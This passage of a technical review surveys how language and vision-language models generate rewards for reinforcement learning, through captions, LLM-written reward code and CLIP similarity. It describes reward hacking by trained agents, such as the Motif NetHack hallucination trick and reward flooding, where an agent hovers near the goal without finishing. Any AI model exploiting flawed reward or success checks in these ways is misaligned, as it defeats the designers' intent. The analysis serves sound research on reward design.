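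The false positive reward therefore came from the environment's own success check, and Motif's reward helped the agent reach a situation where that check was wrong. Motif's reward favoured messages about killing monsters and messages offering a corpse to eat, and killing and eating are both steps in the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that cause no such problem separately can produce unwanted behaviour together.

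Motif's captions did not show whether the agent was hallucinating. NetHack displays this as "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen, but the captions contained only the game's messages, and Llama judged each one without its context. Llama therefore could not tell from the text whether a player making progress was hallucinating. The reward model gave one of its lowest scores to "Everything looks SO boring now.", which sounds like a bad outcome out of context but is the message NetHack prints when a hallucination wears off.

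Adding "Hallu" to the captions might not have prevented the trick, because the prompt was about general progress and did not mention the oracle. Changing the success check to require that the agent not be hallucinating did prevent it, and agents could still find the real oracle, though less often. In another experiment, Klissarov and colleagues kept the original check but reworded Llama's prompt without changing its meaning much, and the agents went down the dungeon and found the oracle as intended. This sensitivity to wording makes it hard to predict from a prompt whether an agent will find a loophole.

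### What the text leaves out

The general problem is easy to state. If two states have the same caption, they must get the same reward:

if c(s₁) = c(s₂), then r̂(s₁, g) = r̂(s₂, g)

If two states have the same description but only one achieves the goal, the reward is wrong for at least one of them, however good the language model is. Suppose the goal is to put a mug on the tray of a coffee machine, and the captioner writes "the mug is at the coffee machine" both when the mug is on the tray and when it is on the table in front. If the mug is on the tray in 80 per cent of the states with this caption, a judge that always answers yes will be right 80 per cent of the time. But the policy affects how often each state occurs. If leaving the mug on the table is easier, training may produce mostly that, and the judge could then be wrong nearly every time. Testing the judge on old trajectories would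 not reveal this.

ELLM's captions had gaps of this kind. The list of visible objects did not include counts. It also could not describe a row, so agents could not learn to plant one from the suggested goals. The caption for an action was the action's name, such as "mine stone", and the agent earned the reward for attempting the action in front of the right object. It could therefore earn the reward for trying to mine stone without the required pickaxe.

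Captions written in freer language caused different errors. Du and colleagues trained a captioner partly on human descriptions and found that it led to missed rewards for 11 per cent of achievements on average. It missed every reward for chopping grass, because people had described the result, collecting a sapling, and this was too far from the words "chop grass" to count as a match. The captioner also caused many false positives, especially between achievements with words in common. For example, chopping a tree usually earned the reward for chopping grass. ELLM performed worse with this captioner but still learned a fair number of achievements.

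A reward can still work when the text leaves out information. Motif's agents played NetHack well even though most screens have no message, presumably because killing monsters and opening doors usually go with progress. Missing information matters more when the goal is specific. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) trained separate NetHack skills, including going up, going down and trading with shopkeepers, and found that messages alone gave the language model too little context to reward each one. It added the player's experience and dungeon level, and a description of what had changed over the past 100 steps. A change in dungeon level shows whether the agent went up or down, which a message about opening a door does not.

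The resulting agents reached the Gnomish Mines, a branch of the dungeon, in 46 per cent of attempts, compared with 9 per cent for Motif trained specifically on that task. This improvement can't be attributed to the richer captions alone, because MaestroMotif also used a language model to write code that switches between skills. *SENSEI* (2025) instead skips captions and has a vision–language model compare pairs of images.

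### How the description is organised

A caption can be hard to score even when it contains every necessary fact. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, measured this on 2,454 trajectories from five text environments, covering household chores, science experiments, text adventures, block stacking and a simulated web shop. Their method, StateFactory, uses a language model to turn the text and the goal into separate lists of objects and their attributes, such as a mug whose location is the table. The reward is the similarity between the two lists.

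They measured error with a distance based on the correlation ρ between predicted and true rewards:

D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

The error is 0 when the rewards match perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exactly opposite. Comparing the goal with the raw text gave an average error of 0.57. Replacing the raw text with a summary of the relevant facts reduced the error to 0.43, a list of objects reduced it to 0.35, and separate attributes for each object reduced it to 0.30. A phrase like "blue mug on the table" mixes colour with location, so moving the mug changes only part of what the similarity score measures.

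The "true" rewards in this test are approximate, because in successful attempts they mostly rise by the same amount at each expert step, whether or not the steps matter equally. Shen and colleagues also used their scores to choose between possible actions, which raised an agent's success rate on household chores from 34 to 56 per cent. They did not train a policy on the scores, so the agent could not learn to exploit errors in them.

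A language model asked directly for a score between 0 and 1 came close to StateFactory overall, with an error of 0.32. It had lower errors than StateFactory in block stacking (0.36 against 0.43) and in the text adventures (0.12 against 0.20). The block-stacking captions are direct translations of the simulator's record of which block is on which, so they already contain the facts that decide success and little else.

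## Language models that write reward functions as code

A simulator already stores the position of every block or mug, so nobody has to put those facts into words before scoring them. Given the instruction and a list of the variables with their types and meanings, a language model can write a program that reads the numbers directly. For the mug task, it might write this:

```python
def reward(gripper_pos, mug_pos, tray_pos, mug_tilt, gripper_open):
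    reach = exp(-10 * distance(gripper_pos, mug_pos))
    place = exp(-10 * distance(mug_pos, tray_pos))
    done = (distance(mug_pos, tray_pos) < 0.02
            and mug_tilt < 0.1 and gripper_open)
    total = 0.2 * reach + 0.8 * place - 0.1 * mug_tilt + 5.0 * done
    return total, {"reach": reach, "place": place,
                   "tilt": mug_tilt, "done": done}
```

Distances are in metres and the tilt is in radians. The term `reach` rises towards 1 as the gripper nears the mug, and `place` rises towards 1 as the mug nears the tray. The weights 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 5.0 set how much each term counts. If the gripper is holding the mug upright, the reward per step is about 0.24 when the mug is 30 cm from the tray and about 0.69 when it is 5 cm away. Releasing the mug on the tray earns the bonus of 5 and ends the attempt.

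The code contains a lot of guesses, including the weights, the 2 cm cut-off and the 10 inside each exponential. It is hard to tell whether they are good without training a policy, so much of the research since 2023 has focused on testing and correcting them.

### Eureka

The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built around GPT-4. It works in rounds:

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and action variables, leaving out any existing reward. The prompt adds the task description and some general tips, such as returning each term separately.
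2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards independently of each other. Some don't run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 did.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy with each working candidate.
4. A task score F, which comes with the benchmark, measures how well each policy does the task. Eureka picks the candidate whose policy has the highest score.
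5. A program summarises that candidate's training as text, listing the value of each reward term and of F at regular intervals. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection.
6. The next prompt contains the best candidate and its summary, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the five-round search five times, training up to 400 policies.

GPT-4 uses the summary to work out which part of the reward to change. If `tilt` stays the same throughout training, for example, its weight may be too small to affect the policy. When the summary contained only F, the average score on one of the two benchmark suites fell by 28.6 per cent. Two rounds of 16 candidates also did better than a single round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first attempts.

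The experiments covered 29 simulated tasks and ten types of robot. Eureka's rewards outperformed the human-written ones on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The benchmarks' designers had tuned the training settings for the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it searched through many candidates using the same score that was later used for the comparison.

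A single Eureka run with a weaker model can do much worse. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) reports ten Eureka runs on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano and eight candidates per round. On all five tasks, the average result was worse than with the simulator's own reward. On a task where a four-legged robot should run as fast as possible, the average speed was 5.55, compared with 7.04 for the simulator's reward. The best of the ten runs reached 7.82.

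Researchers still use Eureka's loop with current models. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a version with GPT-6 Astra as a baseline, limited to two rounds of two candidates to match the training budget of the other methods.

### Where the definition of success comes from

In Eureka, the written instruction influences which rewards GPT-4 proposes, but Eureka uses F to select among them. On 20 of the 29 tasks, F was a yes-or-no success test that the benchmark's designers had programmed. To use Eureka for the mug task, someone would have to describe the task in words and also write a success test like the `done` line. Eureka would then automate the search for a dense reward that trains a policy to pass that test, which saves a lot of effort.

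If F misses part of what the person wanted, the search does little to preserve it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a finding that feedback as coarse as a success rate can produce policies that reach the goal while ignoring the instruction. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want, or may not exist. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and wrote comments, which replaced the automatic summary. Twenty other people compared the resulting policy with the best one from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments, although it ran slightly slower.

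Cardenoso and Caarls tried to do without F. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a language model reads a written description of the robot and its goal, then proposes its own measure of performance and writes code to compute it. The system does this three times and chooses the best candidate reward function by a vote among the three programs. The best of ten runs beat the simulator's reward on four of five tasks, sometimes by less than the variation between training runs. But they chose the best run using measures they had written by hand. Someone without such a measure would not know which of the ten runs to keep, and the average run was again worse than the simulator's reward on every task.

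They also gave LEARN-Opt the handwritten measures of success during the search. The four-legged robot's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the results varied much less between runs. A good handwritten measure therefore still helps considerably, even when a language model can write a substitute.

### Using human comments or rankings instead

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses human feedback to revise the reward. Its prompt replaces the simulator's source code with a short summary, written as Python classes, of the robot, the objects and the available functions. The prompt sometimes also includes an example from a similar task. GPT-4 writes one dense reward. After training, a user watches videos of the policy and comments in ordinary language, and GPT-4 rewrites the reward. The method requires neither a task score nor programming knowledge from the user.

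On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, rewards written without feedback worked about as well as expert-written ones, or better. Feedback helped most when the instruction was ambiguous. When told to make a four-legged robot lie down, the system produced a policy that left the robot on its back, and the user's comment about the torso's orientation fixed this. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent when the first reward was reasonable, but the gains were smaller when it was poor.

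A language model given comments or summaries has to choose new numbers, which it often does badly. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) gives an example from an earlier system. A language model set the target height of a four-legged robot's torso to 0.3 metres and, when asked why, answered that the value was arbitrary. The paper's own method uses GPT-4 to write the structure of the reward but adjusts the numbers by ranking trajectories.

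The system trains a policy for a while, samples several trajectories and lists the final value of each reward feature as text. GPT-4 ranks the trajectories from these descriptions, and the current reward function ranks them by total reward. The system converts these totals into the probability that GPT-4 ranks one trajectory above another, using Motif's formula with an extra factor that allows for ranking mistakes. It then searches for weights and other numbers in the reward function that make GPT-4's ranking more probable, and accepts them only if they reduce the disagreement between the two rankings.

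In a drawer-opening task, for instance, the first reward function gave a large reward for reaching the handle and a small one for pulling it. The policy learned to keep touching the handle, because clumsy pulls broke contact and lowered the reward. GPT-4 ranked trajectories higher when they included more pulling, and the updates raised the weight on pulling.

Zeng and colleagues report 100 per cent success on opening a door and about 95 per cent on opening scissors, compared with almost none for Eureka on either task. The comparison is unfair to Eureka because they trained its policies for only five passes before each revision, and they say these tasks often need hundreds or thousands before success visibly improves. Their method's descriptions cover only the last step, so it can't evaluate tasks where the path matters, such as walking in an S shape.

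### Keeping the parts that work

Eureka rewrites the whole reward function in each round, so a revision that fixes one term can spoil another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, instead keep a pool of named modules. Each module computes one term, such as the distance between gripper and mug, and comes with a description of its inputs and purpose. The reward is a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + w₂m₂(s, a) + … + w_K m_K(s, a)

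The weights combine a language model's judgement of each module's importance with the correlation between that module's reward and the task score during training. In each round, the language model can add, delete or change modules in three copies of the pool, and the system trains a policy for each copy. It merges the modules from copies that came close to or beat the best earlier score. If none did, it goes back to the previous pool.

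Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and a tree-search method called RF-Agent on 17 tasks, giving all three a similar number of training runs. MLREF's average was 25.2 per cent above the better baseline on seven tasks classed as locomotion and 6.6 per cent above it on ten manipulation tasks. The manipulation result depends on a few large gains. MLREF was the best method on only two of the ten tasks. It came second to RF-Agent on a third, involving a kettle, and without that task its average would be about the same as Eureka's.

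In tests on three tasks, MLREF kept 73 per cent of its full performance without the pool and 64 per cent when the language model alone chose the weights. Replacing the language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the older GPT-4o reduced performance more than removing any part did, to 41 per cent of the full system's. MLREF still needs a supplied task score to choose between pools and to calculate the correlations.

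### Rewards for successive subtasks

A language model can also write a measure of progress, which a fixed formula then converts into a reward. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to split each task into subtasks and write two functions. One identifies the current subtask from the state. The other, Φ(s), adds the number of completed subtasks to the completed fraction of the current one. If the mug task consists of reaching, grasping, moving and releasing, then Φ is 2.5 when the mug is halfway to the tray.

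The reward is based on the change in progress:

rₜ = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) + b · success(sₜ₊₁)

Here b is a bonus, and success is 1 if the task's success condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first two terms are called potential-based shaping, and they are the 1999 method of adding guidance without changing which policy is best. Over T steps, their discounted sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because everything in between cancels. The starting progress is the same for every policy. If Φ counts as zero once an attempt has ended, the guidance therefore can't make one policy better than another, and only the bonus matters. This holds even if Φ is badly written, though a bad Φ can slow learning.

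Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated robot-arm tasks. On two of the harder ones, lifting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it reached nearly 100 per cent success, while the baselines stayed below 15 per cent. When they used Φ itself as the reward at each step, the success rate rose and then fell, while the total reward kept increasing.

Their sample code for a pick-and-place task suggests how this can happen. Φ approaches 3 as the object nears its goal, but the code resets it to 1 when the object arrives. A policy that receives Φ as its reward at every step would collect more reward by stopping just short of the goal.

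### Common errors and the tests that catch them

The easiest errors to find are the ones that stop the program, such as an undefined variable. Running the code on sample inputs catches these, and the language model can then try again. Xie and colleagues found that this cut the error rate from 10 per cent to nearly zero. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that 48 per cent of the code from Text2Reward failed to run, compared with 17 per cent for Eureka and 12 per cent for their own method, CARD. Many of the failures involved undefined variables.

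Using the wrong variable does not stop the program if that variable exists. The sample code from Zhang, Gao and colleagues contains two examples. It measures progress in grasping by the height of the robot's hand, so raising an empty hand counts as progress. It also has a variable named for the object's initial distance to the goal that instead contains how far the object has moved.

Using the wrong units is a similar mistake. If the simulator reported distances in centimetres, the `place` term in the mug reward would be exp(−300) at 30 cm, which is practically zero, and it would stay close to zero until the mug was within a few millimetres of its target. Eureka's summary would show that the term hardly changes during training.

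A test that only runs the code also misses badly weighted terms, so CARD adds a second check that applies each revised reward to stored trajectories from earlier training. The reward passes if successful trajectories usually have a higher average reward per step than failed ones. Otherwise, CARD skips training and has the language model revise the reward again. This saves computing time, but the check requires labels for which trajectories succeeded, and it can't assess the first candidate because there are no trajectories yet.

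Averaging reward per step can also hide a serious error. Sun and colleagues use the average because successful attempts often end early, which gives failed ones more time to collect reward. But the training algorithm maximises total reward, so the extra time still favours failed attempts. Suppose a successful attempt earns 0.6 per step for 50 steps, and a failed one earns 0.5 per step for 200. The reward passes the check because the successful attempt has the higher average, but before discounting the totals are 30 for success and 100 for failure.

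The mug reward also has this fault, much like the earlier reward that the arm received for holding the mug. With γ at 0.99, hovering 3 cm above the tray forever gives a return of about 79, while releasing the mug on the tray gives about 6 and ends the attempt. With potential-based shaping, the arm would instead lose a little reward at each step it hovered, and the return for finishing would exceed the return for hovering by exactly the bonus. Giving the `reach` and `place` rewards only once per attempt would also stop the reward from accumulating, but Wang and colleagues point out that one-off bonuses can still change which behaviour is best.

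Wang and colleagues call this fault reward flooding and use a short training run to detect it. Their system flags reward flooding if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 per cent, and flags guidance as too weak if both are below 0.1. The language model receives these warnings and the training results, then revises the reward. On a grid puzzle where the agent must use a key to open a door, the success rate was 2.3 per cent with only the puzzle's own reward and 97.6 per cent after revision. On a harder puzzle, revision raised the success rate from 31.2 to 86.7 per cent, with large differences between runs.

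The alarms themselves may account for little of the gain. Much of it remained when the prompt listed the common faults without saying which had occurred. Wang and colleagues then tested three models, including Claude Opus 5, on two puzzles, giving them the same warnings and full documentation for the first attempt. Revision brought no statistically significant benefit in any of the six comparisons. The alarms also misfired on running tasks, which have no clear point of success.

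Short tests can also mislead because the policy is still weak. *RHyVE* (2026) compares candidate rewards by continuing training from the same partly trained policy with each one. The rankings were unreliable until the policy reached a certain level of skill, which depended on the task. A reward that quickly gets the arm to reach for the mug may look best early on, even if the arm never learns to let go.

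### Dependence on exact state

Reward code usually depends on privileged state, and even a simulator may not expose everything the code needs. Cardenoso and Caarls found that a public version of Eureka measured a running robot's progress with an internal variable missing from the code shown to the language model. LEARN-Opt works from a written description instead of source code, but its reward functions still take the robot's numerical state as input.

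One way to avoid the problem is to use the reward only in simulation and then move the trained policy to a real robot. The robot doesn't need the reward, but the policy may still need the positions of objects. Xie and colleagues transferred policies this way to a real arm that picked up and stacked cubes. Their system estimated each cube's position by combining an image model's outline of the cube with distances from a depth camera.

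The real world also differs from the simulator in friction, weight and other properties. Engineers often vary these properties during training so that the policy can cope with the differences. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, has the language model choose how widely to vary them as well as write the reward. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, DrEureka's policies could control walking robots in the real world without further training.

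The reward code could also use camera-based estimates directly, which would allow training on a real robot, but the reward would be only as accurate as the estimates. The mug reward counts the task as done when the mug is within 2 cm of the target, so a 3 cm error could give the bonus to a misplaced mug or withhold it from one placed correctly. Some goals have no suitable variable. For example, a simulator that doesn't model liquids has no variable for whether the coffee spilled. On a real table, the camera image would show the spill, and models that learn to estimate progress from video use such images directly.

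## Scoring images by their similarity to a goal description

CLIP can score a camera image without coordinates or a written account of the scene. The engineer writes a caption for the finished task, such as "a mug on the tray of a coffee machine", and the text encoder turns it into a vector g once, before training starts. At each step, the image encoder turns the current frame into a vector s. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

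R(s) = (s · g) / (‖s‖ ‖g‖)

Computing the similarity score is fast, and the rest of the training algorithm stays the same. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) measured about 5 milliseconds per frame. A pipeline in which a small VLM described the frame and a text encoder compared the description with the goal took about 2 seconds. However, camera images usually replace the simulator's privileged state only in the reward, and the policy still receives that exact state, as in earlier work and in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026).

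### Goal-baseline regularisation

An image vector also reflects the lighting, the background and everything else in view, so the similarity can change for reasons unrelated to the task. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) proposed a correction called goal-baseline regularisation, in which the engineer writes a second caption that describes the scene without the goal. If the goal caption is "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline caption is "a humanoid robot".

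Let b, g and s be the vectors for the baseline, the goal and the image, all scaled to length 1. The reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0, the formula gives the plain cosine similarity, because ‖s − g‖² equals 2 − 2(s · g) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1, only the position along the line from baseline to goal matters.

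CLIP's vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but an example with three shows the effect. Let the two captions have vectors b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their third components are equal, and this component might represent whether a lamp is on. One frame, s₁ = (0.8, 0.36, 0.48), shows the mug closer to the tray with the lamp on. Another, s₂ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), shows the mug further away with the lamp off.

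The plain similarity of s₁ to the goal is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.856. For s₂ it is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.936, so the worse frame gets the higher reward.

To project a frame onto the line, take the direction d = g − b = (−0.2, 0.6, 0), whose squared length is 0.4. The fraction of the way from baseline to goal is

t = (s − b) · d / 0.4

The value of t is 0.64 for s₁ and 0.44 for s₂. The remaining squared distance to the goal is (1 − t)² × 0.4, or about 0.052 for s₁ and 0.125 for s₂.

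| | s₁ (mug closer, lamp on) | s₂ (mug further, lamp off) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity, α = 0 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Fraction of the way from b to g | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Full projection, α = 1 | 0.974 | 0.937 |

The projection removes the lamp, and the ranking flips. In this example, any α above about 0.44 is enough.

Full projection also removes any relevant features on which the two captions do not differ. If the third component had recorded whether the mug was upright, tipping the mug over would not have changed the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore treat α as a setting to tune, and found that most intermediate values worked better than either 0 or 1. Tuning it requires an independent measure of success, such as a true reward or human labels.

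### Eight poses for a simulated humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP models without further training. They began with two textbook control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. For the pole task, they had to remove the usual rule that ends an attempt when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward teaches the agent to balance the pole, because longer attempts collect more reward.

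Their main test used a simulated humanoid and eight poses, most of which have no standard reward function. They described each pose in a one-sentence caption and kept the first wording they tried. For each pose, they ran training four times and selected the policy with the highest CLIP reward. One of the researchers then watched 100 attempts and counted each as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the steps.

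The humanoid learned five of the eight poses with a 100 per cent success rate: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of attempts. It never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg.

Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round. The other two difficult poses look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not detect such small differences. All of these results used plain similarity. Regularisation with an α of 0.2 made little difference to the three difficult poses, and higher values made the results worse.

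The five successes were an important result in 2023 because a single sentence replaced a reward function that would have been hard to write. The tasks also suited CLIP, since a pose is visible in one frame and the humanoid is the only object and takes up much of the picture.

### Realistic images and camera position

CLIP was trained on images from the web, and many simulators look nothing like them. The standard version of the hill problem, for example, is a very plain drawing. On that version, CLIP's reward was highest in roughly the right place but rose too unevenly on the way there, and no agent learned the task. After Rocamonde and colleagues added realistic textures to the car and the mountain, agents reached 100 per cent success with most values of α.

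The images' appearance also affected the humanoid's success rate. In the simulator's original colours, it knelt in 36 per cent of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91 per cent, and fixing the camera in a position with a better view raised it to 100 per cent. The task and the caption stayed the same, so the low initial success rate came from how CLIP processed the images.

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took images of five Meta-World robot-arm tasks from three viewpoints and found that CLIP's vectors formed groups by viewpoint rather than by task. They also scored every frame of a correct attempt at pressing a button. Similarity to the goal description often fell as the robot got closer to finishing, so a policy trained on that reward would sometimes lose reward for making progress.

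### Model size and EPIC distance

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel using rewards from each of four CLIP models of different sizes. The humanoid succeeded 100 per cent of the time with the largest model, ViT-bigG-14, and never with the other three. Because success rates could not distinguish the three smaller models, the researchers also compared the rewards directly.

They used EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed to compare two reward functions without training a policy. Two reward functions can produce different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does potential-based shaping. EPIC removes the effect of shaping by converting each reward function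 R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s and s′ are the states before and after action a, and E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Shaping subtracts from the average whatever it adds to R(s, a, s′), so C(R) stays the same. The distance is √(1 − ρ) / √2, the formula Shen and colleagues used for text-based rewards, but here ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change ρ, so it doesn't change the distance.

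For a pose, the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 in all others, and the correlation simplifies to

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (m₁ − m₀) / σ

where p is the share of goal states, m₁ and m₀ are the average CLIP rewards in goal states and other states, and σ is the standard deviation of the CLIP reward. If half the frames show kneeling, the averages are 0.29 and 0.27, and σ is 0.02, then ρ is 0.5 and so is the distance. EPIC therefore measures how well CLIP separates kneeling from everything else on average.

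By this measure, the four models improved steadily with size, with no jump between the third and the fourth. Rocamonde and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it probably arises because training pushes the humanoid towards the highest-scoring pose it can reach. If a crouch scores 0.30 and kneeling scores 0.29, the humanoid will learn to crouch. If a slightly better model reverses those scores, the humanoid will learn to kneel. The success rate can then go from 0 to 100 per cent while the averages, and so the EPIC distance, hardly change.

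The choice of frames may also have hidden some errors, because the labelled frames came from policies trained with the largest model and may not include the poses that the smaller models wrongly preferred. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much return is lost by optimising the wrong reward, but the guarantee weakens if the compared transitions don't cover the transitions that the resulting policies produce. A large distance also doesn't prove that the policy will be bad.

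The jump comes from one pose and two training runs per model, so it is weak evidence of how large a model other tasks need. Koussios and colleagues found that smaller models can fail where larger ones from the same family succeed, and that some of these failures can be fixed. Their method adjusts about 0.2 per cent of a CLIP model's parameters during training, using known facts about the task instead of labels. For example, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left should get the same reward as one leaning 15 degrees to the right. With this method, the EPIC distance fell from 0.43 to 0.28 on the pole task and from 0.34 to 0.31 on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target.

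Koussios and colleagues got these results with a small CLIP model that they had already trained partly on the true reward, so that it could solve each task to some extent. The method makes an existing signal more consistent, but they acknowledge that it can't help a model that doesn't recognise what is in the scene.

### Turning similarity into a yes or no

No particular similarity score shows that a goal has been reached, so Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared how well the goal and other possible goals fit the image. They calculated p, the probability that the goal fits the image, as in CLIP's training, but over a list of possible goals instead of the captions in a batch. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. An attempt ends as soon as the agent receives a reward of 1, so it can't collect more by staying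 near the goal.

Suppose the temperature τ is 0.02, the threshold β is 0.5 and the list has three captions, "a mug on the tray", "a mug on the table" and "an empty table". A frame of the mug on the tray has similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.22 to these captions. This gives a p of about 0.72 for the tray caption, which is above β, so the agent gets its reward. With the mug on the table, the similarities are 0.27, 0.28 and 0.22. The similarity to the tray caption is only 0.03 lower, but p falls to about 0.37 and the agent gets no reward.

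The result depends on which alternatives are in the list. Without "a mug on the table", the second frame would get a p of about 0.92 for the tray and earn a false positive reward. Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives from goals they knew were achievable in the same environment. For a new kind of task, somebody would have to think of the outcomes likely to be mistaken for the goal.

Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated home, and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. The true reward, which the agents never received, rose along with CLIP's reward during training, though a gap remained between the two. They saw no reward hacking within their training budget, but their results don't show whether longer training would have led to it.

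Larger models also helped in the simulated home, where Baumli and colleagues compared models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of attempts. They measured precision, the share of rewards that were correct, and recall, the share of successes that received a reward. Raising β usually improves precision but lowers recall. Larger models gave a better trade-off, and agents trained with their rewards also did better on goals kept out of training. This is stronger evidence that size helps than the sudden jump for kneeling, because it covers many goals and the more accurate rewards also produced better agents.

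The wording of the goal description also made a large difference. On the phone tasks, captions such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than commands such as "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues think this is because CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe what a picture shows.

### Video versions

A single frame cannot show movement, so some researchers compare the goal with a short video. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced MineCLIP, which scores the latest 16 frames of a Minecraft game against a written goal. They trained it on 640,000 pairs of YouTube clips and transcripts. On eight tasks with a programmed success test, such as milking a cow or fighting a zombie, they combined its score with a reward for passing the test.

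Averaged over the eight tasks, agents succeeded 37 per cent of the time with MineCLIP, 45 per cent with handwritten dense rewards and 7 per cent with the success test alone. Results varied widely between tasks and between runs. Agents given the original CLIP model's reward never succeeded on any task, probably because Minecraft's blocky animals look so unlike real ones. Training on videos of the game solved that problem, but few tasks have hundreds of thousands of narrated videos. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) criticises MineCLIP for mostly matching the things named in the goal. A policy would then get much of the reward for a goal involving a cow just by looking at one.

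RoboCLIP, by Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), gives one reward at the end of each attempt. A model trained on videos of people doing everyday activities turns 32 frames of the attempt into a vector, and the reward is the dot product of that vector and the goal's vector. The goal can be a sentence or a video of someone doing the task. With goals given only as sentences, robots in Meta-World learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button. They earned more than twice the true reward of two imitation methods that had learned from a single demonstration.

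The reward was not enough for coffee-push, the Meta-World task closest to putting a mug under a coffee machine. On harder tasks like this, the robot sometimes approached the right object but failed to finish, and it needed further training on a demonstration. Sontakke and colleagues also used the true reward to choose which version of each policy to keep, which they could not do for a task without one.

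The original kind of CLIP gave no useful signal when applied to the last frame of each attempt. This doesn't contradict the humanoid results, because a kneeling robot looks very different from a standing one, whereas pressing a button changes only a few pixels.

### What a similarity score cannot express

For the goal "a mug under a coffee machine", both objects are in view from the start, so the similarity will be fairly high before the robot has moved, even though success depends entirely on whether the mug is under the machine. Goal-baseline regularisation could in principle isolate this relation, with "a mug and a coffee machine" as the baseline. But this works only if CLIP's vectors represent the relation reliably, and the web captions it was trained on seldom mention such relations.

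More or better captions may not fully solve the problem. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem comes from reducing an image and a sentence to one vector each and comparing the two by cosine similarity. They list the properties an ideal set of vectors should have, and prove that vectors that correctly represent basic image content cannot also correctly represent which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, or negation.

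In the proof, the vector for an image of a mug and a tray must be close to the vectors for "mug" and "tray" and far from those for all other objects. The best choice is the sum of the "mug" and "tray" vectors, scaled to length 1. If colours combined in the same way, a red mug on a blue tray would have the same vector as a blue mug on a red tray, because both sums would contain the vectors for "red", "mug", "blue" and "tray". A reward based on those vectors would be the same for both scenes.

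The proof assumes an idealised world in which each object has one typical image and the vectors of many different objects add up to roughly zero, so it doesn't determine how badly a real model will do on a particular task. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP scored 0.31 on What'sUp, a test of spatial relations, and that a modified version trained on spatial examples scored 0.54. This training helps, but a reward that is wrong about spatial relations nearly half the time would still be poor for training a robot.

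Kang and colleagues suggest keeping more information by comparing every word with every small patch of the image, then training a small network to score the whole grid of similarities. This improved results on a range of tests, but the network needs training data, and the researchers did not use its score to train a policy.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Similarity to a text or image goal is still a standard way to reward behaviours specified in language, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, devotes a section to it. Recent robot systems rarely use the plain score alone. Zhou and colleagues, for example, changed almost every part of the method and added the resulting score to a reward for completing the task.

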